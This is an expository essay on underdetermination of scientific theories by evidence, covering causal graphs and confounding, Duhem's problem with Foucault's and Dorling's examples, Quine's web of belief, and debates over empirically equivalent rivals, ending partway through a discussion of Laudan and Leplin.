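# Underdetermination of theories by evidence and the choice among causal explanations that fit the same data

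## What it means for evidence to leave a choice open

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence does not settle which of several incompatible accounts to believe. Kyle Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) uses the example of a hypothetical finding that children who spend more time on violent video games behave more aggressively on the playground. The games may cause the aggression, but the same correlation would appear if aggressive children preferred violent games and sought them out, or if a third factor, such as bullying or neglect at home, made children prone to both. The familiar warning that correlation does not imply causation describes this kind of underdetermination.

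Evidence of this sort still narrows the options. Stanford also describes a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The bill rules out six oranges but leaves open one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and so on. Similarly, a strong correlation counts against the idea that gaming and aggression are unrelated, but it doesn't settle how they are related. In *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025), the philosopher Dana Tulodziecki adds that a thorough investigation may leave the motive of a crime open, and that a doctor with plenty of test results may still have several possible causes for a headache.

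### Two distinctions

Philosophers use "underdetermination" for two problems. The first, *holist underdetermination*, arises when a theory's prediction fails. A psychologist who believes that violent games cause aggression might predict more fights among children who got a violent game for Christmas, and then find no difference. Her prediction also relied on auxiliary assumptions, the background claims a researcher needs to draw a prediction from a hypothesis. She assumed that the children played the game, that the teachers who counted the fights agreed on what a fight is, and that any effect lasts from the evening until the next day's break. Either her hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result does not show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem for physics in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended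 it to all knowledge.

In *contrastive underdetermination*, a body of evidence supports two or more rival theories. The three stories about the video games are an example, because each explains what the researchers found and no prediction has failed.

Stanford points out that solving one problem would not solve the other. Suppose the psychologist knew that only the games could explain the correlation. If a prediction failed next year, she would still have to decide whether to blame her view of games or the teachers' counting. And if she knew that the counting was at fault, she could not infer from that whether neglect explains the rest of her data equally well. In *Psychology’s Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it* (2025), Oude Maatman argues that psychology's trouble is that its data underdetermine its theories to a high degree in both the holist and the contrastive way,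 and that writing the theories out as formal models does not solve this.

The other distinction is how long underdetermination lasts. It is *transient* (the philosopher Lawrence Sklar's word) if further evidence could end it, and *permanent* if no possible evidence could. The video game case looks transient, because researchers could measure how aggressive children are at four, before any of them has used a console, find out which of them suffer neglect, or run an experiment. Tulodziecki suggests that underdetermination is "arguably" permanent for some of the rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, which share their equations but disagree about what the equations describe.

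Tulodziecki herself doubts that this distinction is much use. A theory makes predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, so the defender of a losing theory can always change the assumptions to fit each new result. A string of temporary ties then amounts to a permanent one. This is right as a point of logic, though it leaves open whether it is reasonable to keep changing the assumptions. The argument does not apply when both sides agree to keep the auxiliary assumptions fixed, because there is then a definite answer to whether any further observation could separate the two theories.

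Two theories are *empirically equivalent* when they make the same predictions about everything that could be observed. For underdetermination they must also be logically incompatible, since otherwise they might be variants of one theory that a person could accept together. Two theories supported by equally good but different evidence do not meet this definition. The two explanations of the correlation between video games and aggression do not meet it either. Both fit what a passive observer would see in this one set of data, but they predict different results if somebody intervenes. If games cause aggression, taking the consoles away should make children less aggressive, but if aggressive children merely seek the games out, it should not.

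### Doubts about everything

Some underdetermination is not specific to science. In the *First Meditation* (1641), Descartes supposes that an evil spirit, "supremely powerful and cunning", devotes all its efforts to deceiving him, so that the sky, the earth, colours and sounds are no different from dreams. His experiences would be the same whether or not the spirit existed, so they underdetermine whether there is an external world. Descartes still calls his ordinary opinions "highly probable" and more rational to believe than to deny. He introduces the spirit to help him withhold assent from anything less than certain.

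In 1955, Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about the emeralds that people will first examine after the date. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which terms need a date depends on which ones we start with. If we start with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green), then the definition of "green" needs a date. John Norton's *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (2004) replies that this symmetry holds only in contrived settings, and that ordinarily further facts distinguish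 green from grue. Norton thinks this leaves only the old observation that any pattern can continue in more than one way. David Hume had already made that point about bread, which has always nourished people but might not tomorrow.

Neither puzzle helps anyone decide whether video games cause the fights. If a demon is staging the playground, then the games, the neglect, the fights and the correlation are all illusions. The doubt applies equally to "there are forty children in this yard", which is not a scientific theory. By contrast, the suspicion that neglect is the cause casts doubt only on the causal claim and leaves the yard, the children and the correlation as they were. Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argues more generally that recipes for producing a rival to any theory merely exchange underdetermination for "familiar philosophical chestnuts". Tulodziecki describes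 a trade-off: the firmer the guarantee that every theory has a rival, the less of a problem the rivals pose for science in particular.

This does not refute the sceptic, but it means that whatever justifies people in believing that yards and children exist, if anything does, also justifies scientists in rejecting the demon hypothesis. Underdetermination is a problem specific to science only if scientists have some reason to take the rival explanations seriously, as they do with neglect at home.

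### Causal graphs

Rival causal stories are easier to compare once they are in a common notation. A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to effects. Write G for the hours a child spends on violent games, A for the child's aggression on the playground and N for neglect at home. The three stories are then:

- Games cause aggression: G → A
- Aggressive children seek out the games: A → G
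- Neglect causes both: G ← N → A

These explanations can also be combined. Neglect could cause both G and A while the games make A worse, in which case the last graph needs an added arrow from G to A.

An arrow stands for a *direct* cause, but only relative to the variables in the graph. If games cause aggression by getting children used to violence, a researcher who adds that variable will replace G → A with one arrow from G to the new variable and another from the new variable to A. The graphs also contain no loops. If gaming makes a child more aggressive and aggression leads to more gaming, researchers usually give each week its own variables, so that this week's gaming affects next week's aggression. A graph shows which variables depend on which, but not the size or sign of the effect. G → A would be correct whether an hour of play made a child much more aggressive, slightly more aggressive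 or calmer.

What connects graphs to data is *conditional independence*. Two variables are independent if knowing one is no help in predicting the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if knowing one is no help *once the third is known*. In symbols, A and G are independent given N when

P(A | G, N) = P(A | N),

that is, when the probability of aggression among children with a given level of neglect is the same however much they play. Some invented numbers show how this can hold alongside a strong correlation. Take 200 children, half of whom suffer neglect, and suppose that neglect causes both gaming and aggression while gaming itself does nothing.

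| | Aggressive, among heavy players | Aggressive, among light players |
|---|---|---|
| Children who suffer neglect | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Other children | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All children | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

In the bottom row, heavy players are more than twice as likely to be aggressive. The difference disappears within each of the upper rows, so philosophers say that neglect *screens off* gaming from aggression. Heavy players are more aggressive overall only because so many of them are neglected.

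A common cause that makes two variables correlate in this way is a *confounder*. A researcher who has measured the confounder can compare people who match on it, as the table does. If nobody has measured it, it is a *hidden* confounder, and only the bottom row is available. That row looks the same as it would if games caused aggression.

The way out, where it is practicable, is to stop watching and start setting. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Christopher Hitchcock, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), explains the idea with equations, one for each variable that has causes in the model. For the video games there might be two:

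G = f(N, other causes of gaming)

A = h(G, N, other causes of aggression)

Intervening on G means replacing the first equation with "G = two hours" and leaving the second unchanged. On the graph, this "breaks the arrows" pointing into G. The arrows out of G stay, so the change can spread only to whatever gaming affects. We can therefore learn something about a child's home by observing that the child plays for two hours a day, but not by making the child play that long.

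Randomisation is a practical way of breaking the causal arrows that lead to heavy play. If a coin toss decides which of the 200 children play heavily, neglect, temperament and the parents' rules no longer influence how much each child plays. Each group will contain about 50 neglected children and 50 others. If gaming has no effect on aggression, about 25 + 5 = 30 children in each group will be aggressive, and the earlier gap between 42% and 18% will disappear. If a gap remains that is too large to be due to chance, the games are causing it. The coin toss also rules out the explanation that aggressive children seek out the games, because a child's aggression can no longer affect how much they play.

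This works even if the researcher has not measured neglect or thought of it, because the coin cuts every arrow into G, including arrows from causes that nobody has identified. In a small trial, however, the neglected children may by chance end up mostly in one group, though this becomes less likely as the numbers grow. Children may also ignore their instructions, and then the coin is no longer the only thing that determines how much they play. Finally, the assignment must not affect aggression by some other route, as it would if the heavy players also got more attention from adults.

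### Three assumptions for learning causes from correlations

Researchers will not randomly assign children to five years of violent games, let alone to neglect, so much causal research has to begin from correlations. The difficulty goes back to Hume. Conor Mayo-Wilson, in *The Limits of Piecemeal Causal Inference*, gives the example that nobody observes overeating *causing* obesity, only a person eating and, some time later, a heavier person. To infer causal relationships from correlations, researchers usually rely on three assumptions.

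The *causal Markov condition* states that a variable, given its direct causes, is statistically independent of everything it does not affect. On the graph G ← N → A, aggression has one direct cause, neglect, and does not affect gaming. So once neglect is known, gaming should not help predict aggression, as the upper rows of the table show. The condition also implies that variables with no causal connection should not correlate. If gaming and aggression do correlate, and not by chance, some causal connection must link them.

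Researchers disagree about the status of this condition. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats it as a theorem about systems in which the modelled and omitted causes together determine each variable exactly, and the omitted causes are independent of one another. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat it more as an empirical claim about well-chosen variables, and argue that anyone who trusts a randomised trial has already accepted a case of it. Randomisation removes every arrow into the treatment, but to conclude from a remaining correlation that the treatment works, one must also assume that causally unconnected things do not correlate. This is a strong argument for the condition in ordinary research, but the condition can fail. Certain pairs of quantum particles correlate although neither affects the other and no local common cause screens them off. The condition can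 also fail when measurement is crude. If a survey records neglect only as "yes" or "no", the worst-treated children in the "yes" group may both play more and fight more, so the correlation will persist within that group.

*Faithfulness* is the assumption that the only independences in the data are those the causal graph implies. The Markov condition lets a researcher infer missing correlations from missing arrows, and faithfulness allows the reverse inference. It does so by ruling out causal effects that cancel exactly. Suppose each extra hour of gaming a week adds 0.3 fights a month because the child gets used to violence, but also takes half an hour away from time in the playground, and each weekly hour there adds 0.6 fights a month. The net effect is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. Gaming and fighting would then be uncorrelated although gaming affects fighting in two ways, and a researcher who assumed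 faithfulness would wrongly conclude that there is no causal connection between them.

For linear systems like the one just described, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that the values which cancel exactly have measure zero, so values drawn at random from a continuous range have probability zero of cancelling exactly. But exact cancellation remains possible, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models treats faithfulness as a rule of method, a preference for graphs that imply an independence over graphs that merely allow it. Near-cancellation is probably the bigger danger in practice, because it leaves a faint correlation that, as Mayo-Wilson notes, a small study can easily miss.

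The last assumption is that there are *no hidden common causes*, meaning that every common cause of two variables in the graph is also in the graph. Suppose a survey collects data on gaming (G) and aggression (A) but not on home life. Under this assumption, only G → A or A → G can explain the correlation, and both are wrong if neglect is the real cause. Leaving neglect off the diagram is therefore a substantive claim. By the usual convention, a double-headed arrow between G and A marks a common cause outside the diagram, and leaving out the arrow means that there is no such cause.

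Of the three assumptions, a critic of the video game survey would attack this one first, with good reason. Bullying, temperament, older brothers and many other things could each influence both variables, and measuring some of them does not show that the list is complete. Researchers do not need the assumption for a variable they randomise, because a coin toss decides its value and nothing that causes fights affects the toss. For a variable they can only observe, they have to defend the assumption case by case, using what they know about children.

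## Why a failed prediction does not show which assumption is false

Assumptions like the one about hidden common causes enter into every test of a theory, including tests that have nothing to do with correlations. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, pointed out that a physicist who tests a hypothesis relies on many other propositions, some to work out what should happen and some to tell whether it did. If H is the hypothesis and A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions, the prediction P follows only from all of them together:

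If H and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ, then P.

If the prediction P is false, then at least one of the hypothesis H and the auxiliary assumptions is false, but logic does not show which. A physicist who blames H assumes that all the auxiliaries are true, so the conclusion is only as justified as the physicist's confidence in them.

One of Duhem's examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarised light, which is light that vibrates in a single direction. F. E. Neumann had proposed a rule about which direction that is. Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But he had also assumed that the brightness of light at a point depends on the vibration's average kinetic energy. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's rule is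 consistent with the result if brightness depends on the average potential energy instead.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer what is wrong from the state of the whole patient, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and examine them one at a time. He thought the problem was much less serious outside physics. A physiologist who believes that a certain nerve root controls movement can cut it and see whether the animal still moves. But Duhem conceded that physiologists rely on a good deal of physics whenever they read a thermometer. And the psychologist who predicted more fights after Christmas had the same problem without using any physics. Most later philosophers have applied the argument to every science, and it is hard to see a reason to limit it to physics.

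### Foucault's experiment

Duhem's best-known example concerns the nature of light. In the early nineteenth century some physicists followed Newton in thinking that light consists of fast particles, while others thought that it consists of waves in a medium they called the ether. Both sides could explain refraction, the bending of light as it enters water, but they needed opposite changes of speed to do it. In Newton's theory, the water pulls on the particles as they reach the surface. The pull is at right angles to the surface, so it does not alter the part of the velocity that runs along the surface. If i and r are the angles between the ray and the perpendicular, in air and in water, then

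speed in air × sin i = speed in water × sin r.

Light bends towards the perpendicular when it enters water. The particle theory of light explains this by implying that light travels faster in water than in air, while Christiaan Huygens's wave theory implies that it travels more slowly.

In 1838 the French physicist François Arago proposed to settle the matter by measuring which speed is greater, and promised that the result would decide "mathematically" between the theories. Léon Foucault made the measurement in 1850. He used a rotating mirror to turn a difference in travel time into a difference in the position of two spots of light, one of which came through water. He found that light travels more slowly in water.

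Duhem commented that this refuted Newton's *system* of optics but left open which part of the system was wrong. It might be the idea that light consists of particles, or one of the assumptions about how water acts on them. He thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to. Morizot (2023), in *De l'impossibilité de l'expérience cruciale en physique*, shows that such a theory already existed. Isaac Barrow, who taught Newton at Cambridge, held that light consists of particles that move more slowly in water. He treated a ray as a beam with some width. The side that reaches the water first slows down while the other side is still moving fast through the air, so the beam swings towards the perpendicular. Robert Hooke, by contrast, thought that light was a vibration that travelled faster in water. So the choice between particles and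 vibrations did not by itself imply whether light was faster in air or in water.

But not every repair would have worked. In 1927 Alexander Wood suggested rescuing Newton's particle theory by supposing that friction along the surface slows the particles while their motion into the water stays the same. As Morizot reports, the historian A. I. Sabra later showed that this would keep the ratio of the *cosines* of the two angles constant, whereas in experiments the ratio of the sines is constant. Wood's repair agrees with Foucault's result but contradicts the law of refraction, which the theory was supposed to explain. Sabra concluded that Foucault did refute the idea that light rays are the paths of material particles obeying Newton's laws of motion, which is a substantial result, though less than Arago had promised.

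Duhem concluded that physics has no *crucial experiments*, meaning experiments that refute one of two theories and thereby prove the other. He had a further reason that would apply even if physicists knew which hypothesis to blame. Refuting a statement in geometry proves its negation, but refuting "light is particles" does not prove "light is waves in a medium", because light might be something else. James Clerk Maxwell later described light as a periodic electrical disturbance, which was not one of Arago's two options.

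Cassini (2015) defends crucial experiments, using Foucault's measurement and a similar one that Hippolyte Fizeau made in the same year. He argues that scientists can always describe the result in terms that both sides accept. The experiment can then confirm one theory and disconfirm its rival without being decisive. This is a reasonable use of "crucial", and it is compatible with Duhem's arguments that such experiments cannot provide proof.

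When a prediction fails, one physicist may add corrections to save the main hypothesis and another may start again from new principles. Neither is being illogical, but Duhem thought that one of them might still be unreasonable, and he called the ability to tell which "good sense". Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory of light for years by adding one assumption after another, and he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem wrote that logic did not force Biot to do so, but that resisting any longer would have shown a lack of good sense. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that both sides in a dispute usually claim to have it.

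### Neptune and Vulcan

Two episodes in astronomy show how little evidence scientists may have when they use good sense to decide which assumption to give up. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. The prediction depended on the auxiliary assumption that there were only seven planets, and astronomers gave up this assumption and kept Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to explain the discrepancy, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

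Mercury did not move as predicted either. The point at which it comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers tried the same solution and proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun, but no such planet exists. The discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory and accounts for the shift without another planet.

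The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the cases of Neptune and Vulcan to argue that Duhem's appeal to good sense does little to solve the problem. In both cases, the same theory had failed in the same sort of way, and the same assumption was the natural one to give up. If anything, an astronomer had better reason to postulate a planet the second time, because it had worked before. Further evidence distinguished the two cases, since observers found Neptune but never found Vulcan.

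The astronomers who studied Uranus were right to give up the assumption that there were only seven planets, but their success did not show that Newton's theory and their other assumptions were true. Newton's theory was false, although its error was too small to matter for Uranus.

### Quine's web of belief

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) applied the argument even to mathematics and logic. He described our beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges, and philosophers now usually call it a "web of belief". If an experience conflicts with the web, we have to change some of our beliefs, but many different changes would restore the agreement.

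Suppose a woman believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, walks down what she takes to be Elm Street, and sees none. She could give up the belief about the houses, or decide that she is on the wrong street or hallucinating. If she were desperate, she could even change the laws of logic that connect her beliefs with what she expected to see. Quine concluded that people can hold any statement true "come what may" by making drastic enough changes elsewhere in their beliefs. For the same reason, no statement is safe from revision. His example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, the logical principle that either a statement or its negation is true.

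This is a claim about what is possible, and Quine did not recommend pleading hallucination. He thought that people prefer to change their beliefs as little as possible and to keep the whole system simple, so the woman on Elm Street will normally change her mind about the houses. Calling a belief "central" only means that people are unlikely to give it up when a prediction fails. Decades later, Quine regretted claiming that experience tests the whole of science at once, and wrote instead of clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable. This view is closer to Duhem's and better describes Foucault's experiment, which did not test anyone's beliefs about brick houses.

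Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that being able to keep a hypothesis is different from being rational in keeping it. If Quine means that people can keep a belief whatever the evidence, his claim is true but has no consequences for what they ought to believe. If he means that keeping it is always *rational*, he needs an argument, and Laudan finds none in Quine's paper. Redefining "Elm Street" as the name of another street that does have brick houses would preserve the sentence but not the belief it expressed.

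Changing the auxiliary assumptions is a more serious option, and Laudan distinguishes two ways of doing it. One is to delete the assumptions that led to the false prediction without replacing them. This always makes the theory logically compatible with the evidence. If an astronomer deletes "there are seven planets" and adds nothing, Newton's theory no longer implies where Uranus will be, so observations of Uranus can't contradict it. But the theory no longer implies where Saturn will be either, so it also loses the support it got from its successful predictions.

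The other way is to find new assumptions that, together with the theory, imply the observed result. Adams and Leverrier did this for Uranus. Laudan points out that nobody has proved that suitable assumptions always exist, and Wood's failed attempt to save Newton's particles suggests that they can be hard to find. Even where they exist, it might be more reasonable to prefer a theory that doesn't need them. Laudan thinks that the radical conclusions people draw from Quine require every theory to be as well supported as any of its rivals, which would make a flat Earth as credible as a round one. In his later work, Quine seems to have claimed only that some rivals would be tied for best, which is a much weaker thesis.

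The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a reply from Quine's defenders. Laudan rules out unreasonable changes by appealing to rules of good reasoning, such as preferring theories that explain more. But on Quine's view these rules are also beliefs in the web, so they can be revised too. Someone who wanted to keep believing that the Earth is flat could revise the rules as well, and would then be reasoning well by the new rules. Laudan could object that the new rules are bad, but he would have to rely on the old rules to do so.

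The reply shows that there is no neutral position from which to defend all the rules of reasoning at once, but this may not help anyone who wants to keep a particular theory. Adams, Leverrier and their critics agreed about what counted as a good explanation of an orbit, so by that shared standard some responses to the failed prediction were better than others. A doubt about all rules of reasoning applies equally to every belief, like the doubt raised by Descartes's evil spirit, so it gives an astronomer no special reason to doubt the eighth planet.

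The reply matters more when scientists disagree about the rules. Some sociologists of science argue that in such disputes career interests and political loyalties decide which beliefs survive. That may be true of particular cases, but it does not follow from underdetermination. If the evidence leaves a choice open, how people made that choice is a separate, historical question.

### Dividing the blame with probabilities

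Laudan's objection would be more convincing if it included a rule for how much blame each assumption deserves. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem, think they have one. Before the result is known, they give each combination of assumptions a *prior* probability. Afterward, they multiply each prior by the probability of the result given that combination, then rescale the products to add up to one to get the *posterior* probabilities.

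The philosopher Jon Dorling published the standard example in 1979. Over the centuries the Moon appears to speed up slightly in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have derived this from Newton's theory, but Adams later found a mistake in his mathematics, and the corrected calculation no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter. (Tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation, so a clock that relies on that rotation makes the Moon seem to speed up.)

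Let T be the relevant part of Newton's theory and A the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences are negligible. Dorling gives T a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, and treats them as independent, so the prior probability of both is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982) explains the other numbers. If T and A are both true, the observed result is impossible. If A is false, some unknown influence is at work, and Dorling estimates a 1 in 20 chance (0.05) that it produces an effect of about the right size and direction, whether or not T is true. If A is true and T is false, a rival to Newton's theory has to explain the result without such an influence. He estimates that about 1 in 50 of the rivals, weighted by how plausible they seemed, would produce this kind of effect at all. The chance that the effect is the right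 size is again 1 in 20, so the probability of the result is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

| | Prior | Probability of the result | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only T true | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| Only A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| Neither true | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The probability of T therefore falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability of A falls from 0.6 to 0.003. Given these numbers, the astronomers were right to attribute the failed prediction to the tides and were not dogmatic in keeping Newton's theory.

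Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that the Bayesian analysis reconstructs a verdict without justifying it. If T and A are swapped in all the assumptions, the same theorem leads to blaming Newton's theory instead. Answering Duhem's question then requires knowing which probabilities are correct. She also doubts the prior of 0.9 for T, since it leaves only 0.1 for all other theories combined, including those nobody has thought of. John Earman, who is more sympathetic to the Bayesian approach, agrees with her that it does not solve the problem, but he finds it an illuminating way to represent the problem.

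Dorling had already examined what happens when the numbers change in his 1982 paper. The first three rows below give his results. The last row uses the same formula, on the assumption that all the rivals to T would explain the result just as well as an unknown influence would.

| Prior of T | Prior of A | Share of rivals that would explain the result | Posterior of T | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
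| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 in 50 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 in 50 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 in 50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | all | 0.13 | 0.78 |

Large changes in the priors do not change the verdict. In the second and third rows, A starts out more probable than T, but most of the blame still falls on A. Dorling concludes that the share of rivals that could have explained the result determines where the blame falls. The last two rows confirm this, because they have the same priors but the blame shifts from A to T.

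This is a good answer to the charge that a Bayesian can get any verdict by adjusting the priors. It also explains why the same defence would be unreasonable in other cases. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories had led people to expect, so Marx's defenders could not blame an auxiliary assumption with so little loss of confidence in his theory.

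But the answer also makes the verdict depend on the figure of 1 in 50. Dorling has physical reasons for this figure. Most of the serious alternatives to Newton's theory had equations that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, so they could not make the Moon speed up over the long run. Laplace had also shown that an appealing class of theories in which gravity takes time to travel would produce far too large an effect, unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. These reasons cover only known theories, but the figure is also supposed to cover unknown ones, for which it is a guess.

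Mayo proposes a different standard. Scientists may blame an assumption only if they have evidence of an error in it from a severe test, one that would probably have turned out differently if there had been no error. She distinguishes between having no grounds to blame T and having positive grounds to blame A. She argues that the Moon's motion alone supports only the first, because nobody had yet ruled out an error in A and so nobody was entitled to blame Newton. To blame A, astronomers needed evidence about the tides themselves. Her standard also fits the case of Uranus. Before 1846 its orbit did not refute Newton, because there might have been an eighth planet, but astronomers needed a telescope to show that there was one. Such a test needs its own auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how telescopes work, but astronomers can check those on objects they already know, without assuming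 anything about Uranus.

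## Whether every theory has a rival that predicts the same

Astronomers could find out whether there was an eighth planet because "yes" and "no" led them to expect different things in the sky. No telescope would help them choose between two theories that made all the same predictions. Some philosophers think that every theory has a rival of this kind, and that nobody is therefore justified in believing any theory. Pitts (2011), in *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory*, quotes the philosopher André Kukla's version of the argument, which comes to this:

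1. Every theory has indefinitely many empirically equivalent rivals.
2. Empirically equivalent theories are equally believable.
3. Therefore, belief in any theory is arbitrary.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

A comparison with curves can make it seem obvious that every theory has rivals. Suppose measurements at x = 0, 1 and 2 gave y = 0, 1 and 2. The straight line y = x fits them, but so does

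y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three points. If the next measurement gives y = 3 at x = 3, only c = 0 survives, but then a researcher can multiply the added term by (x − 3) and start again. However many points there are, infinitely many curves pass through them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that little follows from this, because scientists seldom test fundamental theories by drawing curves through points. There is also a more direct objection. Any two of these curves disagree somewhere, so a further measurement could separate them.

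Kukla's premise is about rival theories that no measurement could tell apart. *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (De Haro, 2020) compares two ways to define such rivals precisely. Quine required both theories to imply the same statements about all possible observations, including those at places and times nobody can reach. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen required that, for every universe one theory allows, the other allows a universe whose observable part has the same structure.

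### Recipes for making rivals

Van Fraassen's best-known example, from 1980, starts with Newton's belief that the universe as a whole is at absolute rest. Suppose instead that everything in it also drifts in one direction at a constant velocity v, so that a body which would have been at position x at time t is at x + vt. The distances between bodies stay the same, and so do the gravitational forces, which depend on those distances. The accelerations don't change either, because v is constant. Newton's laws relate forces to accelerations, so they still hold in the drifting universe. Astronomers can't detect the motion, because they drift along with their rulers, their clocks and everything else. Each speed and direction of drift therefore gives a different rival to Newton's theory that predicts the same observations.

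Unlike this recipe, which works on one theory, Kukla's recipes start from any theory T. One rival holds that everything T implies about observable things is true but that T itself is false. Another holds that the world behaves as T implies when somebody is observing it but differently the rest of the time, so that Neptune, for example, keeps to its orbit only when an astronomer is looking. A third holds that powerful beings manipulate our experience to make T seem true.

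Stanford objects that Kukla's rivals repeat Descartes's evil demon hypothesis. He objects to van Fraassen's recipe on different grounds. It adds to Newton's theory a claim that, according to the theory itself, nobody could have evidence for or against. A sensible Newtonian can drop the addition and have no opinion about how fast the universe as a whole is moving. If she does believe that it is at rest, and is wrong, nearly everything else she believes about masses, forces and orbits is still true. Acuña, in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, also concludes that van Fraassen's variants are harmless.

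The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that there is no general guarantee that a theory can do without the part on which its variants disagree. Newton, for example, did not see how mechanics could work without absolute velocity, which modern physicists consider unnecessary.

The philosopher John Earman also denies that the problem is only general scepticism. He argued in 1993 that even someone who trusts Bayesian reasoning has more reason to worry about conclusions about unobservable things than about conclusions about observable things that nobody has yet observed. He added that a few real examples from physics are enough to suggest that "only a lack of imagination" stops us from finding such examples everywhere.

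Most philosophers of science have not accepted that every theory has a serious rival that makes the same predictions. The convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics, which is a poor sample of science. Philip Kitcher asks to see the rival first and then decides whether it is serious enough to worry about, which seems reasonable. Kukla's recipes give every theory a rival, but only of the kind that says an evil spirit produces our observations. Whether theories have serious rivals with the same predictions therefore has to be settled by examples.

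### Equivalence that does not last

In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that even if two theories really do make the same predictions now, they might not always do so. New instruments change what people can observe, and auxiliary assumptions change as knowledge grows. A theory that predicts nothing about some quantity today may predict a great deal once somebody discovers a law that connects the quantity to something measurable. Two theories are therefore equivalent only relative to the science of a particular time.

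Laudan and Leplin applied this argument to van Fraassen's drifting universes. They imagined a particle, the "bason", that arises only if the universe has an absolute velocity, because the motion supplies the energy to create it. Physicists who detected basons would have evidence that the universe is moving. De Haro (2021), in *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories*, replies that this hardly deserves to be called a scientific theory. He has a point, since critics who dismiss Kukla's rivals as contrived can't consistently rely on a contrived particle.

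A better example is Type II Newton–Cartan theory, a non-relativistic theory of gravity that Wolf, Sanchioni and Read (2023) discuss in *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity*. Its predictions for the three classic tests of general relativity (the shift in Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight by the Sun, and the effect of gravity on the colour of light) are identical to Einstein's. The theory first appeared in print in 2014, so nobody had to choose between the two when those tests took place. Had anyone thought of it earlier, the tests could not have settled the choice. Only measurements of gravitational waves count against the theory, because it seems unable to account for them.

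Defenders of the argument from equivalence have two answers to Laudan and Leplin. One is that if changing auxiliary assumptions can make two theories' predictions differ, the comparison should include those assumptions, if necessary up to a complete "system of the world". Two complete systems have no outside assumptions left to change, so they could remain equivalent, but examples are much harder to find. Quine, who introduced the idea of equivalent systems of the world, found no good example and called it an "open question" whether our best system has such a rival.

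The other answer is that a theory is underdetermined as long as it has *some* equivalent rival at any given time, even if the rival changes. If an instrument eliminates today's rival, another may take its place. This is a good answer to the claim that temporary equivalence is harmless, because people have to decide what to believe at particular times. But it doesn't show that a replacement will be available. Van Fraassen's example shows that variants of Newton's theory are easy to make, though a Newtonian can avoid choosing among them by having no opinion on the point where they differ.

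### Whether the same predictions mean the same support

Laudan and Leplin also reject the premise that equivalent theories are equally believable. The premise assumes that the only evidence for or against a theory is whether its own predictions come true. They argue that results a theory doesn't predict can also count as evidence for or against it, and that a correct prediction doesn't always support the theory.

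A true prediction may give a theory no support. Suppose somebody claims that reading scripture regularly causes puberty in boys. The claim predicts that a particular boy who reads scripture regularly will reach puberty, and he does. This is no evidence for the claim, because every serious alternative predicts it too. Conversely, evidence may support a hypothesis that does not predict it. One black crow is some evidence that the next crow will be black, although the hypothesis that the next crow will be black implies nothing about the color of the first.

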